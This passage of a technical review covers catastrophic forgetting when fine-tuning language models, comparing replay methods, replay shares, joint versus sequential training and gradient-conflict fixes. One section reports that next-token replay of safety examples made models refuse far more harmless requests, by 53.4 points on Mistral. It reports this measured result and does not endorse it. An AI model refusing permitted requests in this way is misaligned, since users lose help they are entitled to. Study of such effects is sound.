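$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}} - \eta\lambda\, \|g_{\text{old}}\|^2.$$

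The first term is the effect of the new domain, which can raise or lower the old loss. Replay adds the second term, which is negative whenever the gradient of the old loss is nonzero. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version and proves that the step lowers the old loss if the sum of the two terms is negative and $\eta$ is small enough.

In the earlier example with two weights, the second step on the new loss alone raises the old loss from 0.05 to 0.162. With replay and $\lambda = 1$, the same step lowers it to 0.032. If $\lambda$ were below 0.8, the old loss would still rise at this point, but more slowly than without replay.

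Replay computes the old gradient at the current weights, which matters because a saved gradient can become misleading as the weights move. Suppose the old loss is $\tfrac12(x^2+z^2)$ and a developer saves its gradient at $(1, 0)$, which is also $(1, 0)$. Judged by the saved gradient, moving the weights to $(1, 1)$ looks harmless because the move is at right angles to it, but the old loss doubles from 0.5 to 1. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is $(1, 1)$, so replay would push both weights back at that point. Ma and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the old loss can keep growing even when every update satisfies a constraint based on a saved gradient.

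The example also suggests why a small amount of replay can be enough. With two weights and $\lambda = 0.01$, both losses still fall to zero, although the final approach is about 40 times slower than learning the new domain. With one weight, the same $\lambda$ reduces the final old loss only from 5 to 4.1. A little replay can therefore prevent avoidable interference if training lasts long enough, but it does little when the model lacks capacity. Van de Ven and colleagues explain the effectiveness of small amounts of replay differently, noting that learning something is usually harder than keeping it.

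The argument has two limits. The proof assumes that the optimiser scales the gradient in a fixed way, whereas Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes its scaling during training. The replay examples must also represent the old domain. If their gradient differs from the true one by an error $e$, the second term becomes $-\eta\lambda(\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2 + g_{\text{old}}^\top e)$, and a large enough error pointing against $g_{\text{old}}$ makes replay add to the forgetting.

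### Two kinds of replay loss

The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss, which raises the probability of the tokens that appear in the old text. Alternatively, it can be the KL divergence between the new model's predictions on that text and those of a frozen copy of the old model. Suppose the old model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, and the next word in the text is "dog". The next-token loss pushes "dog" towards 100%, while the KL loss is zero as long as the new model still predicts 70% and 30%.

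If the old model wrote the text itself, the two losses have the same gradient on average. For a text $x$ drawn from the old model $\pi_{\text{old}}$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(x)\big].$$

The first term does not depend on the new weights, and the second is the next-token loss. The KL loss is less noisy because it uses the old model's whole distribution at each position instead of one sampled token. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematics, KL replay led to the least forgetting, and next-token replay was only slightly worse.

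On text from any other source, the two losses have different targets. KL replay preserves the old model's predictions, including its mistakes, while next-token replay moves the model towards the text, which is useful if the text shows exactly the behaviour the developer wants to keep. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, replacing half of the next-token replay with KL replay raised the old loss over the course of training in both models they tested. They measured the loss on the same kind of reference answers that next-token replay trains on, so the comparison favoured next-token replay.

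### How much old data a model needs

In some cases, replay prevents most of the forgetting even when old data makes up only 1% of the new training data. Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in Time*, studied Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion weights that predicts how fluids and other physical systems change over time. They trained it on simulated flow around a cylinder and then on laboratory measurements of the same kind of flow. Without replay, its error on the simulations rose from 0.045 to 0.377. When simulations made up 1% of the data in the second stage, the error stayed below 0.13. Replay therefore prevented about three quarters of the increase, though the error still nearly tripled. Both stages involved the same physical system, so this may be an easy case.

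The most systematic evidence comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They fine-tuned five language models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on 12 domains such as legal text, emails and mathematics. They varied the amount of new data from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining data from 0 to 5%, which made 1,500 runs. The following formula predicted the pretraining loss after fine-tuning:

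$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $L_0$ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of new tokens available, $N$ is the number of weights and $p$ is the share of pretraining data. The other constants depend on the domain. More new data leads to more forgetting, because the model takes longer to reach its best loss on the new domain and drifts further as it trains. Larger models forget less, and in the formula replay has the same effect as multiplying $N$ by $1+Bp$.

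For mathematics, $B$ is 9,135, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger would, and the middle term of the formula shrinks by 96%. For Wikipedia, $B$ is only 287, and 1% replay cuts the term by about half. The other ten domains fall between these two. The rule of thumb that 1% prevents forgetting is therefore too strong for some domains, although 1% always helps a lot. Changing the share of replay does not change the constant $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in almost every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning with a higher learning rate than at the end of pretraining, which would raise the loss even if all the data were old.

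The formula's average error was 0.49% of the total loss. Most of that loss was there before fine-tuning, so the error would be larger as a percentage of the forgetting itself. The formula extrapolated well. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it to models with up to 334 million weights and at most 3 million new tokens, it predicted the results of the larger runs with an error of 0.83%.

A small share also means a small amount of text. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining data by the time it reached its best loss on the new domain. But the text has to be varied, because when the pool held only 32,000 tokens and fine-tuning ran for a long time, the model saw the same passages many times and began to memorise them, so it forgot more of everything else.

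Studies that measure specific skills instead of average loss have mostly used more replay. Ma and colleagues trained Mistral, a language model with 7 billion weights, to label the sentiment of sentences with arbitrary codes. After training on the codes alone, the model correctly answered only about 5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Its accuracy on those questions was 84% with 2% replay, 97% with 5%, 98% with 10% and 99% with 20%. The researchers tested only 23 old questions, over eight runs, so the differences between 97%, 98% and 99% are not meaningful.

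Mistral was also trained on news classification, sentiment classification and data extraction in sequence. Its accuracy on news fell from 82% to 55% without replay, but only to 81% with 10% replay. Nearly all the errors without replay were valid labels that were wrong for the question, so the drop was not just due to a change in output format.

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a reasoning model that had been trained repeatedly on the same solutions was unusually fragile, losing an extra 13.1 points in later training. With replay, in which 6.25% of each batch came from the model's earlier training texts, the extra loss was 1.1 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The researchers tested replay only in a fairly gentle form of later training.

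### Choosing what to replay

If the total amount of training is fixed, replay takes the place of new data. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained models with 4 to 35 billion weights on legal or German text. Larger fixed shares of replay reduced forgetting, but the models also learned the new text less well. The best balance depended on the model and the domain, so finding it required several full training runs.

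Their alternative selects each batch from old and new examples together, giving priority to those with the highest scores. An example's score is its loss under the current model minus its loss under a reference model. The reference for old examples is the original model, so their scores measure how much the current model has forgotten. The reference for new examples is a specialist model trained on the new domain, so their scores measure how much the current model has left to learn. Suppose the loss on an old passage has risen from 2.0 to 2.3, while the current model's loss on a new passage is 2.5 and the specialist's is 2.4. The old passage scores 0.3 and the new one 0.1, so the old passage has priority.

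At the start, every old example scores zero and the model trains on new data. Replay increases as the model begins to forget, mostly drawing on the kinds of text it forgets most. In a model with 12 billion weights learning German, replay ended up at 24% of the data. On legal text, the model adapted as well as it did with replay fixed at 10%, but general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and test scores fell by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The method requires training a specialist first and then scoring twice as many examples as it uses.

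Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, apply a similar principle with less computation. Their method favours old examples that the previous model got right and the new one gets wrong, and it estimates where such examples are common without running the model on the whole pool.

### A robot policy

*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested replay on π0-FAST, a robot policy that predicts arm movements as a sequence of tokens. Its initial success rate on ten simulated tasks was 59.8%. For five tasks on which it did poorly, the researchers collected new demonstrations, each starting where another model predicted that the robot needed help. They then fine-tuned the policy either on these demonstrations alone or on them together with all the original training data. The table shows success rates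 in percent at each run's best checkpoint.

| Training data | Five tasks with new demonstrations | Five other tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 0.4 | 56.4 | 28.4 |
| New and old | 49.2 | 95.6 | 72.4 |

Training on the new data alone worsened performance on tasks the policy already did well, as expected, but it also almost eliminated success on the tasks the new data was supposed to improve. The new demonstrations started partway through a task, so they probably contained too little about how to begin one. Old data was therefore necessary for learning the new skill as well as for retaining the old ones.

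The two runs also differed in how they scaled the robot's inputs and movements. The researchers kept the original scaling in the new-only run because it tends to protect old behaviour, so this difference is unlikely to explain the gap. They replayed the whole original dataset, so it is unclear whether a few percent would have worked as well.

### When the old data is missing

Developers who fine-tune a released model usually do not have its training data. A language model can generate a substitute, because it has learned to imitate the text it trained on. Marek and colleagues do this as follows:

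1. Freeze a copy of the model before the new training begins.
2. Give the copy only the token that marks the beginning of a text, with no question or instruction.
3. Sample the next token from the copy's own probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat until the text reaches a fixed length.
4. At each training step, compute the new loss on a batch of new data and the replay loss on a batch of generated text, then update the weights using the weighted sum.

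They tested the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with about a billion weights. Such a model can answer a user's question but may be unable to write realistic questions, so it is hard to generate a representative set of conversations with it. Prompting with the beginning-of-text token avoids this problem because pretraining documents start with that token. The model still responded with text that resembled pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and a piece of Python code.

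The new domain was Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with about 200,000 training examples. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. They compared two kinds of replay data, text the model had generated itself and public pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3.

| Replay | Effect on forgetting |
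|---|---|
| None | Clear loss on the three tests |
| KL loss, self-generated text | Almost no forgetting |
| KL loss, OLMo 3 data | Almost no forgetting |
| Next-token loss, OLMo 3 data | More forgetting than with no replay |

Their explanation for the last row is that next-token replay made the model learn a second unfamiliar distribution on top of Verilog. KL replay used the same OLMo text only to check that the model's predictions had not changed, so the text did not have to match Llama's original data. The experiment covered only one model and one new domain. The tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show whether replaying pretraining-like text preserves the way an instruction-tuned model talks to users.

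Next-token replay on substitute data sometimes reduces forgetting. Thede and colleagues used another developer's data to protect Qwen models, whose pretraining data is unavailable. Their method reduced the drop in test scores by 60% when a model with 9 billion weights learned legal text, and by 43% when it learned German. Their way of selecting examples may have helped, because a passage that the original model already predicted poorly gets a high score only if its loss has risen since. Still, the method's advantage over fixed replay was smaller than with original data, which suggests that the substitute was a less reliable guide to what Qwen was forgetting.

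Generated data can also miss important skills. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-weight model on Welsh, British culture and the use of a computer terminal. In preliminary runs on a 4-billion-weight model, training without replay lowered the instruction-following score from 88.7 to 86.1 and the mathematics score from 85.8 to 81.7. When the training data also included the model's own answers to chat and instruction-following prompts, the instruction-following score rose to 88.2, but the mathematics score was 81.1. One likely reason mathematics did not recover is that the prompts were not about mathematics, although other settings also changed between the runs.

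For the large model, Drayson used generated answers and some of the original training data for about 22% of the examples. After training, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 93.6 to 94.0, and its accuracy on a small Welsh science test rose from 54% to 72%. The mixture worked, but Drayson did not train a model of this size without replay, so the results don't show how much replay contributed.

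### Replay at high learning rates

A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it slows training. When Marek and colleagues trained small English models on Spanish, lowering the rate had diminishing returns. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without retaining any more English.

With replay, the models could learn Spanish at a high learning rate and reach the same loss in much less time, without the severe forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes. Larger steps move the weights further from the old solution, but replay then corrects them more strongly. Even with replay, a lower rate reduced forgetting somewhat. These models had only 6 million weights, so it is uncertain how much time replay would save in a large model.

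Karli and Fitzgerald found the same trade-off in a robot policy. Without any old data, a learning rate a thousand times lower than the usual peak kept success on the five other tasks at 91.2%. But success on the tasks with new demonstrations reached only 34.4%, compared with 49.2% for replay at the normal rate.

### Gains on the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can speed up learning of the new domain, even though it spends part of the training on something else. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from a new domain, with or without more web text in the mixture. The total number of training steps was the same either way, so any replay during fine-tuning shortened pretraining.

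The benefit of replay was measured as data efficiency, which is how many times more new data training without replay would need to reach the same loss. With the best share of replay, this was 1.87 times for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. (A figure caption in the paper assigns the 1.87 to mathematics, but the section on fine-tuning results by domain assigns it to instruction following.) Code gained little and also tolerated the least replay. Web text in this dataset contains almost no code, so replaying it may have helped less.

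Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. Replaying general instruction data improved accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5%, from 32.86% without replay. This test compared the model's choices with recorded demonstrations instead of letting it complete tasks on live websites. Replaying general text while the model learned Basque improved its accuracy on Basque reasoning questions by up to 2%. Replay also lengthened fine-tuning, since a 50% share of replayed data doubles the number of steps for the same new data, so the extra steps may have contributed to the improvement.

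Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. First, the loss often rises suddenly when fine-tuning begins, and replay may soften the change of data or give the model more time to recover. Second, replay may prevent the model from overfitting to a small amount of new data. In a simple regression problem with few new examples, adding old examples reduced the error in this way, but directly tuning a penalty on the size of the weight changes reduced it further. This suggests that replay is partly a substitute for better regularisation. However, when they tuned weight decay, a standard penalty of this kind, for web navigation, accuracy improved by less than 2%.

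Bethune and colleagues also found that replaying a small share of pretraining data could lower the loss on a new domain, especially for small models with little new data, but too much replay raised the loss again. In their larger set of runs, replay usually had little effect on that loss, so a gain on the new domain is possible but not reliable.

### Late replay

Ma and colleagues tested whether the timing of replay matters by giving each model the same 228 old examples in the same order, either spread evenly over the run or concentrated towards the beginning or end. On Mistral, final accuracy on the old test was 98.4% with even replay and 97.8% with late replay. But averaged over the run, loss on the old data was 0.55 below its starting value with even replay and 0.05 above it with late replay.

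Late replay therefore refreshed old knowledge near the end of training, which may be acceptable if only the final checkpoint matters but is risky if training might stop early or developers use a checkpoint from the middle of the run. Concentrating replay at the beginning kept loss on old data slightly lower on average than spreading it evenly, but only five of the eight Mistral runs with early replay met all the researchers' requirements for old and new performance, compared with all eight with even replay. Thede and colleagues' method also delays replay, but only until loss on old examples rises.

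### Old answers that replay made worse

Replay can also harm the behaviour it is meant to protect. Besides the sentiment codes, Ma and colleagues trained Mistral to name sentiments in ordinary words and to extract structured data from text. They tested it on the original 23 old questions and two further sets of 60. On the original questions, they checked the model's answer only up to the length of the correct one. On the further sets, the model also had to stop at the right point. The table shows the percentage of exact answers to these questions, and accuracy on the new task.

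| New task | Training | Original old questions | Further old questions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment codes | No replay | 5.4 | 3.7 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment codes | 10% replay | 97.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 |
| Sentiment in words | No replay | 47.8 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| Sentiment in words | Replay | 100.0 | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| Data extraction | No replay | 72.8 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Data extraction | Replay | 94.6 | 75.2 | 100.0 |

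On the original questions, replay helped with all three new tasks. On the further questions, it helped greatly with sentiment codes but lowered the share of exact answers by 9 points with sentiment in words and by 22.7 points with data extraction. In those two cases, training without replay had done almost no damage to the further questions, so replay had little damage to prevent.

Part of the loss was in the form of the answers. After training on data extraction with replay, 99.6% of the answers to one of the further sets still had the right content, but only 82.1% matched exactly. The model produced its end-of-text token in all the answers that were wrong only in form, so a failure to stop does not explain the mismatches. On the other set, some answers also had the wrong content. A plausible explanation is that next-token replay made the model answer other old questions more like the replayed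 answers and less in its own way. There were only four runs per method on these two tasks, but the drop after data extraction is large.

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, even replaying all the old data does not always prevent forgetting. Whether it does depends on how the tasks are related and on their order, and learning the tasks with the clearest signal first can help.

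### Replaying safety examples

Further training can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the new data is harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks in sequence, adding 500 safety examples to the 5,000 task examples at each stage. On Mistral, next-token replay left compliance with harmful requests an average of 51.1 points below the original model's rate, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones by 53.4 points.

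Training the model to match the original's outputs on the same examples changed its behaviour much less than next-token replay did. The model complied with harmful requests 5.4 points less often than the original and refused harmless ones 5.1 points more often. Llama showed the same contrast between the two methods. Matching the old outputs is therefore better for preserving safety behaviour that already works. Next-token replay can make a model refuse more harmful requests than it did originally, but the model then also refuses many more harmless ones.

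## Joint training on all domains compared with one domain at a time

As the share of old data grows, replay turns into joint training. With $K$ domains, joint training minimises a weighted sum of their losses,

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{d=1}^{K} w_d\, L_d(\theta).$$

As with replay, developers usually set the weights $w_d$ through the make-up of each batch.

### Why a mixture can fall short

Joint training keeps every domain in the data, so each domain's loss always counts towards the total. A step can still raise one domain's loss if it lowers the others by more, but that domain's gradient then works against further increases. Joint training removes forgetting by design in the sense that no domain goes untrained for a whole stage, but it protects only the domains in the mixture. In an experiment described earlier, joint SFT on several new tasks still lowered a model's general-knowledge score by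 14.3 points.

A jointly trained model can also score below a specialist on a domain that was in the data throughout. At the lowest point of the sum, the domains' gradients cancel:

$$\sum_{d=1}^{K} w_d\, g_d = 0.$$

In the earlier two-weight example, every gradient is zero at that point, and both domains reach their best loss. In the one-weight example, the two gradients are equal and opposite, so a small change to the weight that lowers one domain's loss raises the other's. A perfectly trained specialist has the lowest loss on its own training data that a model of its size can reach, so a joint model of the same size can at best match it on that data. The joint model may do better on new problems, because training on one domain can develop skills needed in another.

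Joint training can also fall short for reasons other than conflict between domains. If one domain's gradients are three times as large as another's, it has three times the influence on each step even when both have the same share of the batch. The model also learns domains at different speeds, but joint training has to use one checkpoint for all of them. Ding and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best validation score for each specialist, which came after 120 steps for creative writing and 705 for QA. Their joint run had its best average after 1,035 steps. By then it had trained on about 66,000 mathematics problems, counting repeats, compared with 134,000 for the mathematics specialist, because mathematics made up a quarter of each batch.

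Compared with each domain's specialist model, the joint model scored 4.1 points lower in code, 2.0 lower in mathematics and 1.2 lower in QA, but 0.7 higher in creative writing. Less training on each domain may explain some of the lower scores, although Ding and colleagues trained every model until its scores stopped improving.

### Every order of three domains

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison of joint and sequential training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion weights, on 5,000 problems per domain. The domains were mathematics, multiple-choice science questions, and logic problems about who is lying and who is truthful. They trained models on the three domains one after another in all six orders, on a mixture of all three, and on each domain alone. The table shows accuracy in percent.

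| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 82.76 | 38.28 | 88.14 | 69.73 |
| Logic → mathematics → science | 84.00 | 36.67 | 87.31 | 69.33 |
| Mathematics → logic → science | 82.56 | 35.86 | 83.00 | 67.14 |
| Mathematics → science → logic | 82.80 | 37.98 | 75.91 | 65.56 |
| Logic → science → mathematics | 76.96 | 29.29 | 81.71 | 62.65 |
| Science → logic → mathematics | 77.96 | 30.40 | 76.20 | 61.52 |
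| Science → mathematics → logic | 78.24 | 26.97 | 63.80 | 56.34 |
| All three mixed | 80.44 | 40.00 | 95.37 | 71.94 |

(The paper gives the best order an average of 69.99, but its three scores average 69.33, which is slightly below the specialists instead of slightly above.)

The order of mathematics and science mattered most. When mathematics came before science, the model ended with scores of 82.6 to 84.0 in mathematics and 35.9 to 38.0 in science. When science came before mathematics, it ended with 77.0 to 78.2 in mathematics and 27.0 to 30.4 in science. These ranges cover every position of logic in the sequence, and they do not overlap. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other puzzles in place of logic, and the results of the six orders again split by whether mathematics or science came first, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

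With mathematics and science alone, the asymmetry was even clearer. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3 in mathematics and 40.8 in science, both above the specialists. The reverse order gave 77.8 in mathematics and 25.4 in science. Science fell from 38.3 to 25.4 because the model forgot some of what it had learned. Forgetting doesn't explain the low mathematics score, since mathematics came last. After training on science, the model learned less mathematics than a fresh copy of the original did.

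Logic shows the same loss of plasticity. Its final score averaged 84.5 when it was trained first, 79.6 when it was second and 69.9 when it was last. Forgetting would produce the opposite pattern. In the worst order, the model was still 24 points below the specialist immediately after training on logic. Replaying old data would not obviously help, since the model had trouble learning the new domain.

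The science scores are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested graduate-level science with GPQA, which offers four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. The original model scored only 8% to 11%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Part of what it learned from training on science may therefore have been how to present an answer, and later training on mathematics may have undone some of that.

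The mixture had the best average in both experiments, but its lead over the best training order depends on the logic scores. On mathematics and science alone, the mixture, the best order and the specialists are within 0.3 points of one another on average. The logic specialist's score of 88.1 may be too low. In tests during training, that specialist reached 97.7% on logic, above the mixture's final 95.4%. The two rounds of testing also gave different scores in the other domains (66.3 and 82.8 for the mathematics specialist), so the test settings probably changed between rounds.

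A more dependable advantage of a mixture is that it avoids the bad orders. The best and worst sequences differed by 13 points on average, and a developer can't easily tell in advance which is which. Three domains can be ordered in 6 ways, and six domains in 720. Results from other models may not help a developer choose. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned QA before mathematics kept both skills, while the reverse order damaged mathematics. Yang and colleagues found that mathematics before science worked better, although Ding and colleagues' QA data also consisted of questions on academic subjects. The difference may be because Ding and colleagues' model had already learned to reason at length, whereas Yang and colleagues started from a base model.

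### A mixture of mathematics and chat

Mixing domains can be harder when they have different kinds of reward. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined mathematics with general chat. Mathematics answers earned a reward of 1 or 0, while a separate model trained on preferences scored the chat answers. The table shows average scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, where "Surgery" refers to two methods for handling conflicting gradients.

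| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat specialist | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics → chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat → mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mixture with global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Mixture with modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |

The model trained on the ordinary mixture scored 2.4 points below the specialist in mathematics and 9.9 points below in chat. Adjusting the proportions did not solve the problem, and the model still scored below the mathematics specialist even when 90% of its data was mathematics.

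Sequential training also left performance in both domains below that of the specialist models. Cai and colleagues link part of this shortfall to entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Training on mathematics usually lowered entropy, and training on chat raised it. A model trained on chat after mathematics therefore produced a narrower range of answers, which may explain why it learned less from the chat rewards. The better order again depended on the model. Across all the tests, Qwen did better with chat first (42.0 compared with 39.7), and Llama 3.1 8B did better with mathematics first (27.9 compared with 21.5).

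The size of the chat shortfall is less certain than it appears from the table, because almost all of it comes from one of three tests. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the mixture scored 26.2 and the chat specialist 57.2. On WildBench, which is based on real users' requests, the mixture scored slightly higher than the specialist, 47.1 to 44.7, and in creative writing it scored one point lower. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain, an ordinary mixture scored 49.3 in chat, above the specialist, so mathematics and chat do not seem to conflict this badly in every mixture.

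### Gradient surgery

Gradient surgery changes the update when two domains' gradients point in opposing directions. The standard version, called PCGrad, calculates the gradient of each domain separately. If $g_i \cdot g_j$ is negative, it removes from $g_i$ the part that opposes $g_j$:

$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j.$$

It does the same to $g_j$, then adds the results. Suppose the gradients are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their ordinary sum is $(0, 1)$, and a small step against it lowers the second loss but leaves the first unchanged. After surgery they become $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a sum of $(0.5, 1.5)$. A step against this sum lowers the second loss by as much as before and also lowers the first.

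Global surgery treats all the weights as one long vector, so it can miss a conflict in one part of the model if the gradients agree strongly elsewhere. For example, if the product $g_i \cdot g_j$ is −1 in one layer and +3 in another, the total is +2 and global surgery changes nothing. A strong conflict in one layer can also cause global surgery to alter the gradients in every layer. Cai and colleagues' modular version compares the gradients separately in each module, such as an attention block or a feed-forward block. This approach fits Ding and colleagues' finding that conflict in some layers and agreement in others nearly cancel over the whole model.

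Modular surgery raised the average score across all tests by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama, compared with ordinary mixing of mathematics and chat. With instruction following as a third domain, the gain was 5.3 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Qwen, where scores for mathematics and chat both fell slightly. The 4.5-point gain on Qwen came mostly from AlpacaEval, where ordinary mixing had scored unusually low.

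The extra calculations took about 163 seconds in a run of about 30 hours. Memory is a bigger problem because the method has to store a separate gradient for every domain, although developers can split these across many processors. Gradient surgery also can't make up for a model's lack of capacity. In the one-weight example, opposing gradients lie on the same line, so the projection removes both and training stops.

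### Looking at two steps together

The gradients at one point may also miss conflicts that appear over several steps. One update may make a token less likely and the next may make it more likely again, so that training partly undoes its own work. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, try to reduce this with a method called OSOL. It changes ordinary joint training in three ways:

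1. At each step, one domain is the focus and its answers get more weight than the others.
2. For each token $a$ in the focus domain's answers, with preceding text $x$, the method calculates how the last update changed its log-probability: $u = \log \pi_k(a \mid x) - \log \pi_{k-1}(a \mid x)$.
3. If $u$ is negative, the method subtracts a small amount from the token's advantage, with the largest subtractions for the tokens that fell most.

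For instance, a token whose probability fell from 20% to 18% has a $u$ of about −0.11. The subtraction makes the next update less likely to raise the token's probability again. Across the focus domain's tokens, the standard deviation of the corrections is only 3% of that of the advantages.

Lin and colleagues tested OSOL on equal amounts of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. Their larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token. The table also includes a KL penalty and CGPO, which uses curvature estimates to adjust the updates. Scores are percentages, and the averages weight each domain equally.

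| Method | 30B: code | 30B: average | 8B: code | 8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 33.10 | 42.79 | 17.51 | 22.41 |
| Ordinary mixture | 26.03 | 43.00 | 21.19 | 35.11 |
| Mixture with KL penalty | 25.40 | 43.12 | 22.49 | 37.00 |
| Modular surgery | 38.58 | 45.60 | 8.83 | 32.66 |
| CGPO | 38.35 | 45.28 | 18.28 | 35.28 |
| OSOL | 45.29 | 48.22 | 21.73 | 37.35 |

Ordinary joint training lowered the larger model's coding score by 7 points, even though a quarter of the data was code. Including a domain in the training data therefore does not guarantee that a model keeps its existing ability in that domain. The training problems may have been too unlike the test, or training on the other domains may have interfered.

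OSOL had the best average on both models, but on the smaller one it beat a simple KL penalty by only 0.35 points. Neither modular surgery nor CGPO reliably fixes negative transfer. Modular surgery did better than ordinary mixing on the larger model but worse on the smaller one, where its coding score fell to half the model's score before RL. CGPO was also inconsistent, and in Ding and colleagues' experiments it averaged 65.30, slightly below the 65.62 of ordinary joint training.

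The evidence for OSOL's explanation is weaker than its scores. In 32 short trials, the amount of backtracking between two updates correlated with damage to mathematics at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69), while the angle between the gradients did not predict damage. The signal OSOL uses, the last change in a token's probability, was only slightly better than chance at identifying the tokens that would rebound (0.567, where 0.5 is chance).

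Removing the corrections lowered the smaller model's average from 37.35 to 36.00, still above ordinary mixing, so the larger weight on one domain at a time accounts for part of the gain. Choosing the size of each correction at random lowered the average to 18.38, below the model's score before training. This suggests that the method can be unstable, though it is hard to see why such small corrections would do so much harm. Lin and colleagues found gaps between joint and single-domain training in a 4-billion-weight model, but they give no specialist scores for the two models in the table, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall OSOL closed.

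### A short return to the damaged domain

Ding and colleagues tested a much simpler remedy. After the four-domain sequence, they briefly trained the model on mathematics again, the only domain where performance had dropped badly. The table compares this refresh with a short period of training on all four domains and with joint training from the beginning. The last column gives the number of steps up to the checkpoint they chose, including all earlier stages.

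| Training | Code | Mathematics | QA | Creative writing | Average | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence only | 50.47 | 57.66 | 62.34 | 86.52 | 64.25 | 1,215 |
| Sequence, then mathematics | 51.05 | 66.04 | 62.49 | 85.96 | 66.39 | 1,350 |
| Sequence, then all four domains | 51.09 | 63.54 | 62.56 | 86.08 | 65.82 | 1,365 |
| Joint training | 48.61 | 64.80 | 62.11 | 86.97 | 65.62 | 1,035 |
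| Four specialists | 52.67 | 66.84 | 63.31 | 86.24 | 67.27 | 1,950 |

The refresh brought the mathematics score to within 0.8 points of the specialist's and barely changed the scores in the other domains. Joint training remained 2.0 points below the specialist, and four-domain replay remained 3.3 points below. One of the mathematics tests had also been used to choose the checkpoints, but leaving it out did not change the ranking.

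The comparison with four-domain replay favours the refresh in mathematics, because all of the refresh data was mathematics. If the replay batches were evenly divided, the refresh used about 35,000 mathematics problems and the replay about 10,000. The refreshed model had also trained for 30% more steps than the jointly trained one. Its average score is 0.6 points higher than replay's and 0.8 higher than joint training's. These differences are small for single runs, but the recovery in mathematics is much too large to be noise of that size.

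The two-weight example shows how a refresh can repair one domain with little harm to another. Training on the new loss alone ended at $(0.5, 0.5)$, with an old loss of 1.25 and a new loss of 0. The old loss depends only on the first weight, so a refresh moves the model to $(0, 0.5)$, which lowers the old loss to 0 and raises the new loss to just 0.125. Another round on the new domain and a second refresh would reduce the new loss to 0.03, and further rounds would approach $(0, 1)$, the solution that joint training finds.

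Ding and colleagues show that this connection is general. If the steps on each domain are small, one on A followed by one on B changes the weights by

$$-\alpha_A g_A - \alpha_B g_B + O(\alpha_A \alpha_B),$$

where $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are the step sizes. Apart from the small last term, this is a single step on a weighted sum of the two losses. Rapid alternation is therefore nearly the same as joint training, and sequential training departs from it as the stages get longer.

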